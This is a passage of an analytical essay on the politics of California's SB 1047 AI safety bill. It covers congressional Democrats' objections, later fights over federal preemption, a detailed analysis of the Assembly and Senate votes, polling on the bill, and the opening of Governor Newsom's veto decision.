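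The two sides also disagreed about whether the standards existed. Lofgren wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet written. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice countered in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to the nine, that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory and that NIST had released some in July.

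Gandhi had the stronger argument about compulsion, because the bill's standard was reasonable care. But Lofgren was right that final guidance did not exist. The July document was only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged in his reply.

The August amendments partly addressed a related complaint, that no developer could certify a model as safe. Even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean full certainty, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that mostly sided with the bill's supporters. The amended standard of reasonable care probably demanded less of developers, but courts had been applying it for centuries.

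But no amendment could make the tests better. Courts often apply the standard of reasonable care to new technologies, but usually after an accident, when they know what went wrong. SB 1047 required developers to apply that standard before release, when they had only the tests to rely on. This was the strongest part of Lofgren's case, though it supports modest duties and public reporting at least as well as it supports no law.

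Her second objection was that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms AI was already causing, including misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Khanna had made a similar point. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he wanted regulation to protect workers and address deepfakes and growing wealth inequality, and he thought SB 1047 would be ineffective.

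Wiener had a good answer to the charge of neglect, which was that California's Legislature usually considers proposals one at a time, while Congress often combines many on a subject in one large bill. He listed nine other pending AI bills, on subjects including deepfake pornography, deceptive election material and automated decisions about people. More than 50 had been introduced that session, and about 30 were still under consideration. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too. Newsom eventually signed 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call, so SB 1047 evidently did not prevent laws on more familiar harms.

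It was harder to settle whether the catastrophic risks were real enough to justify a law. Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. Wiener replied that his bill addressed dangers that national security officials took seriously, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, not Terminator-style extinction. He cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Gandhi cited a study in which researchers had modified GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking abilities.

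Lofgren's demand for evidence was unreasonable if she meant past casualties, since the bill was supposed to prevent the first catastrophe, but fairer if she meant careful experiments on how much a model helps an attacker who already has internet access. The supporters' letters contained more expert warnings than such experiments.

As an alternative, Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An advantage of this approach is that attackers need materials and equipment whether their instructions come from a Californian model, a foreign one or a textbook. But the rules would not address cyberattacks, which the bill also covered and which don't require such tools. The rules were also compatible with testing the models.

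### Open models and companies leaving

Like Li, Lofgren feared that liability for misuse would stop developers from releasing open models, and she stressed the harm to small companies that relied on those models. The eight members told Newsom that developers could not completely control what users did with their products, and that trying to do so might violate users' privacy.

Lofgren had some support from the Biden administration. In July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Wiener often pointed out that SB 1047 addressed the same dangers as President Biden's executive order on AI. Lofgren could reply that one of Biden's agencies had recommended a lighter approach to open models.

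Like Li, she wrote that nobody would want to build on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. That claim was already doubtful, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that the open-source community could "rest easy". Wiener gave her his usual reply that the shutdown duty was limited.

Brookings found the June text ambiguous because one phrase limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, while another mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments removed the ambiguity, and Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the complaint to Rivas.

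Gandhi pointed to the $10 million fine-tuning rule, but the worry about liability remained. The rule protected developers only from expensive modifications, and cheap ones were the bigger problem. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over that altered copy, and a jury might have decided that the developer should never have released a model with dangerous abilities.

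Developers' hesitation to publish models is close to what Lofgren feared, but causing it was partly the purpose of the bill. If a model could help kill large numbers of people, making its developer hesitate to publish it would be a benefit. Brookings also pointed out that existing tort law might already require similar care, in which case the bill would have changed less than either side thought.

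Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the bill would fail to achieve its own goals, because a developer in another state could release a model that Californians would then download. Wiener replied that the bill covered every developer doing business in California. This answered the objection for a company like Meta, which could hardly abandon the state, but was less convincing for a foreign developer that published a model online and sold nothing in California.

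Their argument about competition was weaker. Like a16z, they worried about regulatory capture, so they wanted small companies to be able to "safely comply with the same requirements as large firms". But they also said the bill would hurt small companies, and one of Wiener's main defenses was that it exempted them. Extending the rules to start-ups would have imposed the burden that the trade associations complained about most.

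Lofgren was more careful than some industry lobbyists about whether companies would leave California. She wrote that there was a real risk of developers incorporating elsewhere or withholding models from the state and, like a16z, cited Meta's caution in Europe. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, who said that the region's technology industry "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation". Neither could be certain how companies would react to the law, but the amendments had given them less reason to leave.

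### Districts, donors and a House seat

Some of the bill's supporters doubted that these arguments were the real reason for the opposition. Gandhi wrote that the nine had used arguments that "clearly echo talking points" from companies resisting regulation. The San Francisco Chronicle also noticed the resemblance, and CalChamber publicized Lofgren's letter two days after she sent it. But people who agree often use the same arguments, so the resemblance alone does not establish who persuaded whom.

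Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff talked regularly to academics, civil society groups, federal agencies, companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capitalists. The two lawmakers relied most on the Democratic staff of the Science Committee, many of them scientists and engineers, who sent Lofgren a memo on the amendments.

Lofgren and Eshoo also disagreed with the companies on some points, which suggests they were not simply repeating what companies told them. Both supported the whistleblower protections, which even Anthropic had wanted to narrow. Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored discrimination and job losses, and rules on those subjects would have cost the industry money too.

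Geography explains the opposition's leaders better than its other members. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi represented San Francisco. The other five were Peters from San Diego, Bera from the Sacramento suburbs, Cárdenas and Barragán from the Los Angeles area, and Correa from Orange County. Kevin Mullin, whose district lies between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, did not sign the letter opposing the bill. Only four of the nine opponents came from the Bay Area, though the industry explanation implies that most should come from around Silicon Valley.

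Four of the others, Eshoo, Peters, Cárdenas and Barragán, sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees much of the technology industry. Members of that committee know more about technology policy than most, but they also hear from more lobbyists, so their membership doesn't show whether expertise or influence shaped their position. The committee's members didn't all take the same view, either. Doris Matsui of Sacramento, a senior member, did not sign the letter to Newsom.

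Donations are also hard to interpret, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them as well as to those they hope to win over. Members of Congress from technology districts naturally raise money from people who work in technology. A contribution can show a tie, but it doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's position on SB 1047.

San Francisco provides a better comparison because Pelosi, Breed and Wiener all answered to voters in the city, which is home to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wiener wrote the bill, and the other two opposed it. They shared constituents, so the split might instead reflect their different jobs. Breed, as a mayor running for reelection that November, had reason to worry about local employers. Pelosi, as a former Speaker, had reason to think about her party's relations with the industry nationally. This gives some support to the idea that Democrats' positions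 depended on the offices they held, but three politicians are too few to prove it, and they may simply have disagreed.

Some people also suspected that Pelosi's investments influenced her view of the bill. Her husband, Paul Pelosi, is an investor, and her financial disclosures have included large holdings in technology companies, among them Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. These holdings gave her family a financial interest in the industry. That they influenced her view is only an inference, and not an especially strong one, because SB 1047 put its duties on the developers of AI models and hardly any on chipmakers.

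Politico reported a more personal theory about Wiener and Pelosi's daughter Christine, which Pelosi denied in an interview with KQED on August 29. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, adding that she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious".

Wiener did run for Pelosi's seat, as Politico had said he might. He formally entered the race in October 2025, before Pelosi had announced whether she would run again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025). His ambition makes the theory more plausible, but it is not evidence of what she was thinking a year earlier. The theory also does not explain why the other eight objected. Lofgren had objected nine days before Pelosi, and Pelosi's statement relied heavily on what Lofgren had written.

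### The preference for federal rules

Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they opposed the bill partly because they believed California should defer to Congress on frontier models. They did not think states should always defer, and pointed out that they had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution against federal preemption. But they considered frontier models different because the United States was competing with China and only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

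Wiener had told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Gandhi added that SB 1047 would not have stopped Congress from passing a law that overrode it. This was a strong reply. A state law might have been awkward to replace once companies had adapted to it, but that is a fairly small drawback if the alternative is no law. Pelosi did not promise a federal law either. She said Congress was still considering "if and what standards and guardrails" to legislate.

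Pelosi had taken a very different view of state technology law in September 2018, when she appeared with Wiener in San Francisco to support his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. "California will lead the way," she told the audience (Pelosi, 2018, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*). She called it "a joy to behold" Wiener taking up the cause, and praised Eshoo as "the queen of net neutrality".

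The two cases differ in ways that could justify her change. In 2018, the Trump administration had repealed federal net neutrality rules, and California was trying to restore them. In 2024, a Democratic president was in office and had ordered federal agencies to work on AI. Pelosi may have thought that states should step in when the federal government refuses to act, but not while it is making progress. But the industry explanation fits just as well, because the net neutrality bill restricted internet providers such as Verizon, while SB 1047 would have restricted AI developers in and around Silicon Valley. Her support for the 2018 bill does show that she had no general objection to California regulating technology.

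After the veto, Lofgren again said that the issue belonged "at the federal level" and that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, then wrote to Pelosi and members who had requested the veto, including Lofgren. He reminded them that they had supported the whistleblower protections and urged them to lead on these in Congress (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

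The request was well chosen because protecting whistleblowers did not depend on better safety tests or create problems for open models. California acted first, adopting whistleblower protections in SB 53 in 2025. The nine Democrats could propose a federal law, but their party could not pass one alone because Republicans controlled the House throughout this period and the Senate from January 2025. Khanna later proposed federal rules of his own.

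In May 2025, House Republicans offered a very different federal policy. They added a provision to a large budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have blocked more than 20 California laws from the previous year and threatened 30 pending bills in the state, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). The provision contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

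On May 20, members of the California Legislature (2025) objected in a letter to the leaders of both parties in the House, with copies to all 52 of the state's representatives. The 35 signers were, by IVN's count, 32 Democrats and three Republicans. The Democrats included Wiener, as well as Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who both had important roles in the Assembly's AI legislation. The Republicans were Juan Alanis, Joe Patterson and Carl DeMaio.

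The legislators called the moratorium "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional." Their legal argument relied on *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about sports gambling. Congress can regulate companies itself and displace conflicting state laws, but under *Murphy* it cannot order states not to legislate. The legislators argued that the moratorium did this. No court had to decide the question because the Senate soon removed the provision.

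The letter's examples of harm were sexual deepfakes of children, chatbots that encouraged children to hurt themselves, and violent pornography. It did not mention pathogens or attacks on the electric grid. Its examples were much closer to the "demonstrable" harms that Lofgren had accused SB 1047 of ignoring, which probably made it easier for Republicans to sign. The letter also accepted that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and supported targeted federal regulation. Wiener and the three Republicans could therefore agree that Congress should write rules, as long as it did not stop states from writing their own in the meantime.

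The House passed the budget bill by one vote on May 22. On June 5, Doris Matsui led a group of California colleagues in a letter asking Senate leaders to remove the bill's moratorium on state AI laws. They objected to stopping those laws "without any meaningful federal alternative" and denied that safeguards would make the country lose its lead in AI, according to her office's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025). They also cited the House task force whose work Pelosi had mentioned in 2024, which had warned of the risks of a moratorium and recommended that Congress commission a study of existing federal and state rules. A study, though useful, was much less than the standards and guardrails that Pelosi had said Congress was considering.

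The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Matsui and three colleagues organized another letter against this version on June 12. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Tom Umberg and Aisha Wahab, two Democratic state senators who had signed the California letter, welcomed the result in San José Spotlight's *California lawmakers celebrate AI moratorium stripped from bill*. Wahab, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said a moratorium would have prevented California from establishing "necessary oversight of AI".

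By November, Republicans were considering putting a moratorium in the annual defense bill, and President Trump was reportedly preparing an executive order against state AI laws. Matsui organized a further letter on November 26, which 81 House Democrats signed (Doris Matsui's office, 2025). Of the nine opponents of SB 1047, Pelosi, Khanna and Bera signed. Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not, and Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress.

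Pelosi, Khanna and Bera, who signed the letter, accepted much of what Wiener and Gandhi had told them in 2024. The letter complained that the federal government had "yet to enact, or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. It called SB 53, California's new law on frontier models, "a common-sense framework". Someone who believed that only Congress should regulate frontier models would have had trouble signing that, so jurisdiction is a weak explanation for the three members' opposition to SB 1047. They may have objected to the bill's contents, or come to trust the states more once Trump was back in office.

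The industry explanation fits this evidence better. To defend SB 53, the letter cited Anthropic's endorsement and favorable responses from OpenAI and Meta. Pelosi, Khanna and Bera had opposed SB 1047, which most large developers fought, and then supported SB 53, which large developers could accept. But SB 53 was milder, and a member who sincerely thought SB 1047 went too far could have taken the same two positions.

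Lofgren's statements show why a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. When Trump issued his order on December 11, she called it unlawful and said he should work with both parties in Congress on a federal standard, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). House Science Committee Democrats also recorded her later telling the committee that Congress should not preempt states "while we twiddle our thumbs".

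Wiener could have made the same argument in 2024. But Lofgren's two positions are compatible, because asking a state to hold back on one subject is different from forbidding every state to act on almost any AI issue. She also asked for federal rules both in 2024 and after the order. The jurisdiction explanation fits her best of the nine.

Congress was still at an early stage of AI legislation in the summer of 2026. On June 25 the Science Committee approved ten AI bills, which is only the first step toward making them law, and Zoe Lofgren called this a win (Lofgren's office, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026). *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) lists bills on AI education, guidelines for federal data and the reporting of flaws in AI systems among them. Nine days before the vote, state lawmakers had written to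 Congress to oppose another attempt at preemption, the proposed Great American AI Act, which would ban certain state AI laws for three years (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

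## How legislators voted and what polls of voters showed

Members of Congress could only write letters about SB 1047, while California's legislators had to vote on it. Most Democrats voted yes, and most Republicans voted no or did not vote, so party explains these votes much better than it explains the positions of Pelosi and her colleagues. But about a quarter of the Assembly's Democrats did not vote for the bill, and nearly every Republican in the Assembly voted for other AI rules on the same day.

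### Committees and the Senate

Republicans mostly did not vote on SB 1047 in committee. At the first Senate committee, on April 2, nine Democrats voted yes and the two Republicans, Roger Niello and Scott Wilk, did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). On May 16, five Democrats on another Senate committee voted yes, and Open States shows no vote from Kelly Seyarto or from Brian Jones, the Senate's Republican leader. In the Assembly's privacy committee on June 18, eight Democrats voted yes, with no vote from Republicans Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon or Josh Hoover. No Democrat voted against the bill in these three votes.

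The three Assembly Republicans' missing committee votes in June are hard to interpret. LegiScan's *Roll Call* counts them as absent, while Open States lists them under "other". All three voted no on the Assembly floor in August, so their missing votes were probably what Bill Essayli called "a polite 'no'". They may also have become firmer opponents over the summer as lobbying intensified.

Republicans voted yes once in committee, when the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file. LegiScan records that vote as 7–0, with both Republicans in favor. This routine step postponed a decision because of the bill's cost, so the vote doesn't show whether the two Republicans liked the bill.

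The full Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, according to Vote Smart. This version was tougher than the final bill because it still created the Frontier Model Division, the state regulator that Wiener later dropped. Democrats then held 32 of the 40 seats, so the totals would fit every Democrat voting yes, one Republican voting no and the other seven not voting, although other combinations are possible. Senators were willing to vote no that day, and nine opposed SB 1022, a bill on enforcing civil rights. In May, Republican senators do not seem to have felt they had to take a stand on frontier AI.

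On August 29, the Senate voted 30 to 9 to accept the Assembly's changes to SB 1047. Marie Alvarado-Gil had switched from the Democrats to the Republicans earlier that month, leaving the Senate with 31 Democrats and nine Republicans. The totals match a party-line vote with one Democrat not voting. If the senators did divide that way, the gap in support between the parties was 100 percentage points.

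Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though amendments had weakened the bill. A likely cause is the campaign against the bill, which had barely started in May and by late August included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Pelosi and the trade associations. The stage of the process may also have mattered. In May a senator could let a colleague's bill go to the other house and expect changes, whereas the August vote sent it to the governor.

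### The Assembly vote on August 28

Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura County, presented the bill in the Assembly on August 28. The debate and vote took at most fifteen minutes, judging by the times in the official record, California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). It records a vote of 48 to 16 and names everyone who voted, but doesn't list their parties. However, the 17 members who voted against an elections bill, SB 1337, that afternoon were the chamber's 17 Republicans. The other 62 members were Democrats, and one seat was vacant.

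| | Yes | No | Not voting | Yes, among those who voted | Yes, among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (62) | 46 | 7 | 9 | 87% | 74% |
| Republicans (17) | 2 | 9 | 6 | 18% | 12% |
| Party gap | | | | 69 points | 62 points |

Among members who voted, 46 of 53 Democrats and 2 of 11 Republicans supported the bill, a gap of 69 percentage points. That is three times the gap on a typical bill, which is about 23 points according to averages from CalMatters. Counting members who did not vote narrows the gap only slightly, to 62 points, because it lowers the share in favor in both parties, by 13 points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans.

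The second figure is better only if the missing members were withholding support, but two of them, Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on leave because of illness. Excluding them, 46 of 60 Democrats voted yes, and the gap is 65 points.

That leaves seven Democrats: Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. All seven voted on the housing bill immediately before SB 1047 and the product safety bill immediately after it, as did all six Republicans who did not vote on SB 1047. It is unlikely that all thirteen happened to leave the room for the quarter of an hour in between. Nguyen could not have left because she was presiding, and she could have voted from the chair, as she had on other bills earlier that afternoon.

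These members almost certainly chose not to vote. Some may have been undecided, or unwilling to offend either Wiener or the companies, rather than opposed to the bill. But they withheld votes that the bill might have needed. Including the seven who voted no, 14 of the 60 Democrats present (23 percent) declined to support a Democratic bill that the Speaker voted for.

Speaker Robert Rivas voted yes, although Lofgren and Eshoo had asked him nine days earlier to reject the bill. James Gallagher, the Republican leader in the Assembly (California State Assembly, *Assembly Daily File*, 2024), did not vote. He would probably have voted no if he had wanted to make opposition to SB 1047 a party cause.

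### Why the press reported 41 to 9

That day, Ghaffary (2024) in Bloomberg and LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported 41 votes in favor and 9 against. Both figures are seven votes lower than the official ones.

The most likely explanation is that reporters used the count announced in the chamber. In the Assembly, the presiding officer reads out the totals as soon as the clerk closes the roll, as a CalMatters floor transcript for another bill shows. Members can then add their votes until the end of the day if this does not change the outcome. The Journal prints a notice when members switch their votes, and that day it printed several for other bills but none for SB 1047. So it seems that nobody switched and that fourteen members added their votes after the announcement, seven on each side.

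If so, the bill had exactly the 41 votes it needed when the roll closed, and the seven later supporters voted when they could no longer change the outcome. Some may have been busy, since legislators hold many conversations during the last week of a session. Others may have waited until they knew they would not be responsible for the result. The record does not identify them, but the possibility that some waited is a reason not to treat all 48 yes votes as equally strong support. It is also relevant to Thad Kousser's remark that legislators like to leave a difficult decision to the governor.

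### The seven Democrats who voted no

Seven of the 62 Democrats in the caucus voted against SB 1047. That was a large number for Sacramento, where Democrats rarely vote no. On the 55 bills that came before SB 1047 in that day's Journal, they cast eight no votes altogether, and never more than three on one bill.

The seven were Jasmeet Bains of Kern County, Jacqui Irwin of Thousand Oaks, Evan Low of Silicon Valley, Kevin McCarty of Sacramento, Cottie Petrie-Norris of Irvine, Luz Rivas of the San Fernando Valley and Avelino Valencia of Anaheim. Bains had already shown that she was willing to dissent alone by opposing Newsom's gas-price bill, and the party had punished her for it.

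The industry explanation fits this list poorly. It implies that the no votes should have come mostly from districts full of technology companies, but of those who voted no, only Low represented such a district, which included Apple's home city of Cupertino. Every other Assembly member from the Bay Area voted yes, apart from Ortega, who was ill. Those voting yes included Marc Berman, whose district contained Google's home city of Mountain View, and Matt Haney and Phil Ting, the two members for San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. None of the seven Democrats who were present but did not vote came from the Bay Area.

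The industry may still have influenced votes, since companies can lobby or give money to legislators from anywhere in the state, and trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce have members in Anaheim and Bakersfield too. But having AI companies as constituents clearly did not turn Assembly Democrats against the bill. Wiener represented San Francisco and worked with Bay Area colleagues, and their familiarity with him may have helped him there.

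The offices these members were seeking fit the pattern better. Three of the seven were running for offices outside the Legislature, where they would need new donors and allies. Low was running for the congressional seat that Anna Eshoo was giving up, and Luz Rivas for the one that Tony Cárdenas was giving up. Eshoo and Cárdenas had both publicly opposed the bill, signing the letter that asked Newsom to veto it. McCarty was running for mayor of Sacramento.

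This partly supports the explanation that legislators' votes were influenced by the offices they were seeking, but there are exceptions. Laura Friedman was also running for Congress that fall, in a district next to Rivas's, and voted yes. Bains, Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia were not leaving for another office that year and still voted no. Low may also have been thinking of the technology companies in his Assembly district, which was in the same region as the congressional seat he wanted.

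Irwin, one of the seven, supported SB 1047 in the privacy committee on June 18 but opposed it on the floor ten weeks later, after amendments had removed the perjury penalty and the new regulator. Members often vote for a bill in committee only to let it continue, perhaps hoping for further changes. Irwin did support some AI regulation. About an hour and a half before the floor vote, she had presented a bill to the Assembly that would have set standards for the AI systems the state buys.

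The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis of Visalia and Marie Waldron of northern San Diego County. Both were leaving the Assembly at the end of the year, so they had less to fear from their party or donors. That is at best part of why they voted yes, since Jim Patterson of Fresno, another departing Republican, voted no.

### Other AI bills on the same day

Three of the four other AI bills listed here that came up on August 28 drew no Republican opposition, which suggests that Republicans did not dislike AI regulation in general.

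| Bill | What it did | Democrats (yes–no–not voting) | Republicans (yes–no–not voting) | Party gap, voters | Party gap, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Standards for AI systems that the state buys | 59–0–3 | 16–0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| SB 942 | Tools and labels to identify AI-generated content | 58–0–4 | 15–0–2 | 0 | 5 |
| SB 926 | Criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes | 60–0–2 | 15–0–2 | 0 | 9 |
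| AB 2655 | Removal or labeling of election deepfakes by large platforms | 59–0–3 | 0–8–9 | 100 | 95 |

SB 942 is the most useful comparison because it put duties on companies that build widely used generative AI. It required them to give the public a free way to check whether their systems had produced an image, video or recording. Fifteen Republicans voted for it, including eight of the nine who voted against SB 1047. The ninth, Jim Patterson, did not vote on SB 942.

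AB 2655 divided the parties more sharply than SB 1047 did. It would have made large online platforms remove or label deceptive material about candidates and elections, which raised free speech questions and was bound to be contentious two months before a presidential election. No Democrat opposed it and no Republican supported it. All seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 voted for AB 2655, while Mathis, who had supported SB 1047, voted against AB 2655.

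SB 1047 fell between a partisan bill and a consensus one. The parties voted very differently on it, but unlike AB 2655, it also divided the Democrats. None of the other four bills drew a Democratic no vote, so the seven dissenters objected to this bill in particular, or to the consequences for themselves of voting for it, rather than to AI laws in general.

Republicans seem to have distinguished between bills in a similar way. Gallagher and Essayli, neither of whom voted on SB 1047, both supported AB 2885, which gave state law a single definition of artificial intelligence, according to FastDemocracy. The bills they and their colleagues accepted cost companies little to obey, dealt with familiar harms such as fraud and sexual abuse, or applied to the state's own purchases. SB 1047 created large penalties for failing to prevent disasters that had not happened yet. A Republican with an ordinary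 suspicion of regulation and liability could support those other bills and oppose SB 1047 without any particular view about AI.

These votes are also evidence against the jurisdiction explanation, at least for state legislators. All five were state bills on AI, so a member who believed that the subject belonged to Congress should have opposed more than one of them. Juan Alanis and Joe Patterson, who both voted no on SB 1047, signed the letter the next year opposing the federal moratorium and defending California's right to regulate AI.

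### What the votes of a small minority can show

Only 11 of the chamber's 17 Republicans voted, so a few individuals can change the party gap substantially. The gap was 69 points, but it would have been 87 if Mathis and Waldron had voted no, or 50 if two of the Republicans who voted no had voted yes. One Republican changing sides moves the gap by about 9 points, while one Democrat changing sides moves it by less than 2. A difference between 69 points on this bill and, say, 60 on a later one therefore means little.

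The six Republicans who did not vote make the size of the gap between the parties more uncertain. If all six privately favored the bill, which is unlikely, Republican support would have been 8 out of 17, and the gap among legislators with a view would fall to 40 points. If all six opposed it, the gap would be 75 points. Even a 40-point gap is well above the average for an ordinary bill, so it is safe to conclude that party mattered.

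These votes are weaker evidence of what Republicans would have done with power. The 46 Democratic votes were enough to pass SB 1047 without Republican support. Republicans knew that they could not stop the bill, and that nobody would blame them if it passed and drove companies away, or failed and a disaster followed. They therefore risked little by voting no or not voting. A Republican majority would have had to decide whether to hold hearings on such a bill, what to change in it and whether to offer an alternative. The California record does not show what it would have decided. New York and Congress, where Republicans are stronger, provide better tests.

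### Polls on the bill

Supporters of SB 1047 said the public agreed with them. "The vast majority of Californians support this bill," said Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in a press release from Wiener. The polls are mostly consistent with his claim, but almost all came from organizations that wanted the bill to pass, and the one poll from another source found more opposition than support.

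The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, polled Californians three times in the summer of 2024. Support for SB 1047 was 59 percent in early July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August, while opposition was 20, 25 and 13 percent. The margins of error were about four to five points, so the rise in support from July to late August was probably more than chance. The rise does not prove that the campaign for the bill was persuading people, because opposition also rose before it fell, and few voters were likely to be following the amendments.

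David Binder Research, polling for the Center for AI Safety, found that 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, and 86 percent thought AI safety rules were an important priority for the state. In a national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, which is connected with another of the bill's sponsors, 78 percent of registered voters supported SB 1047 and 80 percent thought Newsom should sign it.

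A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor, 46 percent against and 26 percent neutral. Opponents led by 18 points in that poll, while supporters had led by 39 in the institute's July poll. Sampling error cannot account for a 57-point difference between two polls taken in the same year.

The wording of the polls can explain their different results. The institute's July question described a law that would require developers of advanced AI to carry out safety tests, and would make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Before asking for an opinion, the Chamber told people that SB 1047 would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. It added that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats",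 and that some people thought rules like these would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California.

Both questions were slanted, the Chamber's more than the institute's. The institute's question summarized the bill's main duties fairly, but it left out every argument against them, and hardly anyone opposes "appropriate" precautions. The Chamber's question was misleading about the bill itself. The bill's duties on developers applied only to those that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, so few small start-ups would have risked its fines. Earlier versions of the bill included the agency the question mentioned, but Wiener removed it on August 15. The possible fines it listed were roughly right for a developer just above the $100 million threshold.

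A more neutral question would have described the tests, the liability and the likely costs, and given the best argument from each side. The result would probably have fallen between the two polls' results, closer to the institute's, because even the Chamber's very negative description persuaded fewer than half of respondents to oppose the bill. But the size of the swing suggests that most people had no settled opinion about SB 1047 and formed one from the question. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters liked the idea of testing AI for safety and that few would remember how anyone had voted.

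YouGov's national sample is also weaker evidence because it included people in states like Ohio and Texas, who did not stand to lose the Californian jobs and tax revenue that opponents stressed. But its finding of 78 percent support does imply that most Republicans and people who lean Republican supported SB 1047. They made up a little under half of registered voters in 2024, so even if every other voter had supported the bill, the total could not have reached 78 percent unless more than half of the Republican-leaning group did too. The California polls do not allow the same inference, because Republicans are only about a quarter of the state's registered voters.

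According to Wiener's press release, tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill. This fits with the letter from employees of the AI companies and suggests that the industry was not united against regulation. However, most tech workers do not build frontier models and would not have had to comply with the bill, so their support is better evidence of opinion in the wider industry than inside OpenAI or Google.

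If these polls were even roughly right, fear of the voters cannot explain why some Democrats opposed the bill. They must have been moved by their own judgment of it, the views of companies and donors, or their relations with other politicians. This is compatible with the industry explanation and with the part of the office explanation that concerns donors, but it counts against the idea that Democrats in less liberal districts were simply following their constituents.

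### Republican and Democratic voters in 2025

Later national polls found a much smaller gap between Democratic and Republican voters than there had been between the parties' legislators on SB 1047. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans.

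This question was fairer than most of those about SB 1047, since it mentioned a downside of regulation. But it was still easier to agree with than a real bill, because respondents did not have to decide which companies to regulate, how large the penalties should be or who should enforce them. Their answers are more comparable to the Assembly's votes on SB 892 and SB 942, where the gap between the parties was also small, than to its vote on SB 1047. Republican legislators were therefore closer to Republican voters than the gaps of 69 and 9 points suggest. Politicians and voters of both parties accepted AI rules in principle, but legislators divided over a demanding bill.

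Republicans and Democrats were also about equally worried about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The parties differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Donald Trump was president by then, and people of both parties tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency.

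## Governor Newsom's veto

After the Senate's final vote on August 29, 2024, Newsom had a month to decide on SB 1047. He gave a strong hint of his decision on September 17 at Dreamforce, the annual San Francisco conference of the software company Salesforce. On stage he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made this difficult because of its "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024).

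Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes Newsom as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He signed several of those bills, on election deepfakes, during the same appearance.

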